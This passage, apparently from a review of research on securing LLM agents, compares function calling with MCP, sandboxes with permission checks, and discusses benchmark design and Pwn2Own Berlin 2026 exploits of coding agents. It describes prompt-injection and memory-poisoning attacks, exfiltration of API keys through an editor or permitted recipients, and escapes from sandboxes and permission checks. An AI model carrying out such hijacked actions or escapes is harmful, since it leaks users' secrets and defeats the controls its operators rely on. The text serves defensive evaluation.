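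This may be because the judge counted a chain as successful if any of its steps worked. Five independent tries at 35% each would produce at least one success 88% of the time, fairly close to 95%. For MCP on AWS, where the measured rate rose from 51% to 91%, the same calculation gives 97%.

The refusal rates support this reading. Agents on Azure's function calling refused 32% of the five-step chains, and attackers succeeded in 95%. Those figures add up to 127%, so at least 27% of the chains must count as both refused and successful. That makes sense if a chain could count as successful even when the agent refused one of its steps, but not if success required every step.

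This is still a guess, and the longer chains may instead have contained stronger attacks. If the guess is right, the paper's headline range of 91% to 96% means that an attacker who tries five things will usually get one of them past the agent, not that a five-stage bank fraud nearly always works.

### What the study didn't test

Gasmi and colleagues recommend running tools in isolation, particularly for function calling, and mention IsolateGPT and Microsoft's Hyper-V virtual machines as ways to do it, but they tested neither. They set up "optimally secured configurations" as a control but reported no results for them. Those results would have been more useful for choosing a design than the comparison of default configurations.

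The study also measured only attacks and refusals, so an agent that refused every request would have had a perfect score, although no bank could use it.

The models tested, which included OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7, are also out of date. Attack success rates above 50% are far higher than those in the test Anthropic commissioned on its newer models. Progress in models could even change which design looks better, because a model that is harder to fool would lower the 59% and 68% rates but do little to stop an attacker who alters a tool call after the model has written it.

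(The paper's claim that advanced reasoning models are easier to exploit also deserves caution. The two models with the highest attack success rates that it names, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4.1, are not on its own list of reasoning models.)

The study is therefore decent evidence that function calling and MCP have different weak points in their default settings. It doesn't show which of them is more secure or whether a sandbox would have stopped the attacks.

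### Isolation and access control

Rashidi looked for comparisons across a wider range of designs in a July 2026 review of 39 papers. Five of the papers concern isolation and six concern access control, meaning rules about what an agent may do. None of these eleven compared an isolation mechanism with an access-control mechanism on a shared benchmark. They therefore don't show whether IsolateGPT's separate environments or PORTICO's expiring permissions would stop more of the same attacks, or how much a developer would gain by using both.

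The gap is slightly less striking than it seems, because several of the eleven papers had no reason to run such a test. DeltaBox is mainly about fast rollback, another isolation paper is about letting a person take over from an agent, and one of the access-control papers proposes future work. The categories also overlap. Rashidi counts ceLLMate as isolation, although it checks web requests against policies, and AgentBound as access control, although it runs each MCP server in a container.

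Rashidi acknowledges that the search may have missed comparisons published elsewhere. Wu and colleagues' tests of Caper come fairly close to such a comparison, since they ran a trial-run sandbox, a reviewing model and a staging file system on the same sets of tasks. But they built Caper themselves, and they compared ways to review an agent's actions more than ways to confine it.

A more recent study, *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), appeared in October with a dataset of 1,000 cases. The attacks are private because they work, but reviewers and the maintainers of the affected agents can get them on request. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the measurements harder for others to repeat.

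*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. It tests a defence against attacks that plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory. The paper calls this defence a sandbox, but it restricts the tool that recalls memories rather than isolating the agent at the operating-system level. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the sandbox made attacks more successful. However, the undefended agent in that experiment hadn't been working properly, so attacks on it almost never succeeded, and any defence would have appeared to make them more successful.

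With a working baseline, the result reversed. Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded every time without the sandbox, and 74.7% or 45.0% of the time with it, depending on the test condition. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the tests with and without the sandbox took place months apart and used different settings and sample sizes. Many of the remaining attacks succeeded because the agent could reach the same memories through a second tool that the sandbox didn't cover.

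### How to run a fair comparison

Rashidi suggests testing a few isolation and access-control systems against the same set of attacks. The two candidates for that set are Marchand and colleagues' container-escape tests and RedCode, a benchmark of more than 4,000 risky tasks in Python and shell commands.

The choice of attacks could determine which design appears more secure. A rule about email recipients can't stop an attack on a kernel flaw, so policy checks would look worthless in a test made up only of container escapes. Sandboxes would look equally worthless if every attack involved forwarding the user's inbox. A fair test needs both kinds of attack, in proportions that reflect what real users face, with separate results for each kind so that readers can apply their own proportions.

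The comparison must also use the same model, tools and tasks throughout. The harness must stay the same too, except for the feature being tested, because changing the harness changed one model's behaviour a lot in Qu and colleagues' benchmark. Four versions of a single agent would be enough to start with: direct execution and a sandbox, each with and without the same policy check.

The fourth version shows whether the two defences together stop more attacks than either does alone. Suppose the policy check alone lets through 20% of attacks and the sandbox alone 10%. If they fail independently, the combination should let through 2%. If it lets through 10%, the policy check is stopping only attacks that the sandbox would also have stopped.

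Attack success is only one of the things worth measuring:

| Measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | Count ordinary tasks that the agent finishes correctly, with and without an attack under way |
| Attack success rate | Count attempts that achieve a goal fixed in advance, such as the API key arriving at the attacker's server |
| Reach | Place dummy secrets in files, accounts and other machines, and count how many a hijacked agent can read or change |
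| Check-use window | Record the time between each check and the action that relies on it, including the longest cases |
| Prompts per task | Count how often the agent interrupts the user |
| Overhead | Compare time and cost with direct execution on the same tasks |

Improving one measure can worsen another. A total ban on payments, as in Uchibeke's contest, stops theft but also blocks legitimate payments. Asking a person to approve each action may reduce attack success, but it adds approval prompts and can lengthen the time between a check and the action that relies on it from seconds to hours.

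A blocked attack can also do damage. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that a sandbox enforces its limits while a program is running, so a script may complete half its work before the sandbox stops it. A half-updated database could be a serious loss even if the attacker gained nothing. Testers should therefore inspect the files and accounts after every run, including those counted as successful defences.

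### Separating the model from its surroundings

A planted instruction causes harm only if the model follows it and the surrounding software then fails to stop the action:

P(harm) = P(model follows the instruction) × P(action succeeds | model follows it).

The execution design mainly affects the second factor. If the model resists nearly every attack, an experiment will produce too few hijacked agents to reveal much about the design.

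For example, suppose a model follows one planted instruction in 30, and one design lets 30% of the resulting actions succeed while another lets 60% succeed. The overall attack success rates are then 1% and 2%. A tester would need about 2,300 attempts on each design to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Testers could use scripts that always behave like a hijacked agent, as Meng and colleagues did for ceLLMate. The comparison would then be 30% against 60%, and about 40 attempts on each design would be enough. Testers can measure separately how often the real model follows planted instructions, and repeat only that measurement when a new model comes out. Some tests with real models are still needed, because a blocked agent may look for another route that the script doesn't include.

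Attackers will also adapt to a defence, which a fixed list of attacks doesn't account for. *LACUNA* cites research in which adaptive attackers got past filters, specially trained models and reviewing models. Under direct execution, an attacker who wants the developer's API key can upload it. If the agent is in a sandbox without network access, the attacker might go through the developer's editor instead. If a policy check allows messages to a few recipients, the attacker might try to send the key to one of them and collect it from there.

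A design may score well only because the attacks were written for a different one. A tester can allow for this by fixing the attacker's goal but not the method. Each attacker should get a full description of the defence, the same number of attempts and the same amount of computing power.

Even if none of 50 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%.

### Equal attack success, unequal losses

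This example and its figures are invented. A company tests two versions of a coding agent on 1,000 tasks, each with a planted instruction to send files to an outside server. One version runs directly on a developer's laptop. The other runs in a sandbox that holds a private copy of the project and no credentials, but its network rules allow too many sites. In both versions, the attacker receives files in 50 of the 1,000 tasks.

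| | Direct execution | Sandbox with a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 5% | 5% |
| What the attacker gets | The project, SSH keys and cloud credentials | The project |
| Cost of each successful attack | $20,000 | $500 |
| Total loss | $1,000,000 | $25,000 |

The two designs would get the same score on a benchmark that reported only attack success, but the loss under direct execution is 40 times as high because the agent can reach more. Even if all 1,000 attacks on the sandbox succeeded, the loss would be $500,000, half the loss from 50 successful attacks under direct execution.

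Each attacked task costs the company an average of $1,000 under direct execution and $25 in the sandbox, so the sandbox saves $975 per attacked task. If the sandbox adds $1 per task in broken builds and maintenance, it saves money overall once more than about one task in 975 contains such an attack.

These results depend heavily on what the agent works with. If each leak of the project files alone cost $1 million, the totals would be about $51 million and $50 million, and the sandbox would make little difference. It would also make little difference for an email assistant whose most valuable data is the inbox it has to read. In those cases the company would gain more by reducing the attack success rate, for example with tighter network rules or a check on recipients.

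### The Pwn2Own contest

Hacking contests provide a different kind of evidence. At Pwn2Own, security researchers attack up-to-date products in front of judges and win money for zero-days, which are flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. Coding agents had their own category at the Berlin contest in May 2026.

The Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for buying and reporting software flaws, published strict rules for the contest. An attack had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a repository, and work during a common use of the agent. It also had to run code of the contestant's choosing and act outside the agent's intended sandbox and permissions. The products ran with their default settings. The rules excluded modes that skip permission checks, MCP servers not bundled with the product, and jailbreaks that only made the model produce forbidden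 text.

Childs (2026) reports the results day by day in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. The table totals the three days' results for coding agents. A known flaw, which the organisers call a collision, worked on stage, but the vendor already knew about it or another contestant had already used it.

| Product | Attempts | New flaw | Known flaw | Failed | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
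| Anthropic Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $10,000 |
| All coding agents | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | $205,000 |

The contest paid $1,298,250 in total for 47 zero-days, according to Childs. About 16% of the money went to attacks on coding agents, and the rest went to attacks on other products, such as Microsoft's Exchange and SharePoint servers.

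A similar caution applies to the October 2026 contest in Ireland, where hackers again won money for exploits of AI coding tools (Kovacs, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, 2026). *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) gives totals of $1,262,000 and 98 zero-days, but these also cover phones, printers and smart home devices.

The Berlin results are strong evidence that all three leading coding agents had flaws that let a hostile web page or repository take control in ordinary use. They complement the laboratory studies because the contestants had a strong incentive to adapt to each product's defences and the judges could see whether each attack worked.

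However, ten successes in 11 attempts is not an attack success rate in the sense used above. Contestants may spend weeks preparing an exploit and are unlikely to enter one that usually fails. The organisers also had more submissions than they could accept and chose among them.

The results also don't show which product is most secure. The table lists no new flaws for Claude Code, but all three attacks on it worked. Anthropic already knew about the flaw used on the first day, but the product was still vulnerable to it. Five teams attacked Codex and only two attacked Cursor, so the number of flaws found partly reflects how many teams attacked each product.

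The boundaries also differed, because Codex relies on a sandbox by default and Claude Code relies on permission checks. Escaping the sandbox and getting past the permission checks both counted as success, even though they are different achievements.

Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) withholds technical details of the flaws until the disclosure period ends, but traces them to similar causes in all three coding agents. The agents rely on ordinary developer tools that have gained powerful features, and they ask users to accept risks the users may be unable to judge. Both causes match evidence from outside the contest, including Cohen and colleagues' escapes through editors and Git and the low refusal rates in Anthropic's approval experiment.

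The contest also offered prizes for breaking out of the isolation software, with $60,000 for Docker Engine and $100,000 for Firecracker, compared with $40,000 for Claude Code or Codex. The higher prizes suggest that the organisers expected containers and virtual machines to be much harder to break than the agents. The published results list no attempt on Docker Engine or Firecracker, but this is weak evidence that they are secure, and contestants broke related products. Childs and Childs report that in the first two days contestants twice exploited NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. On the third day, a team broke out of a virtual machine on VMware ESXi and ran code in another machine on the same host.
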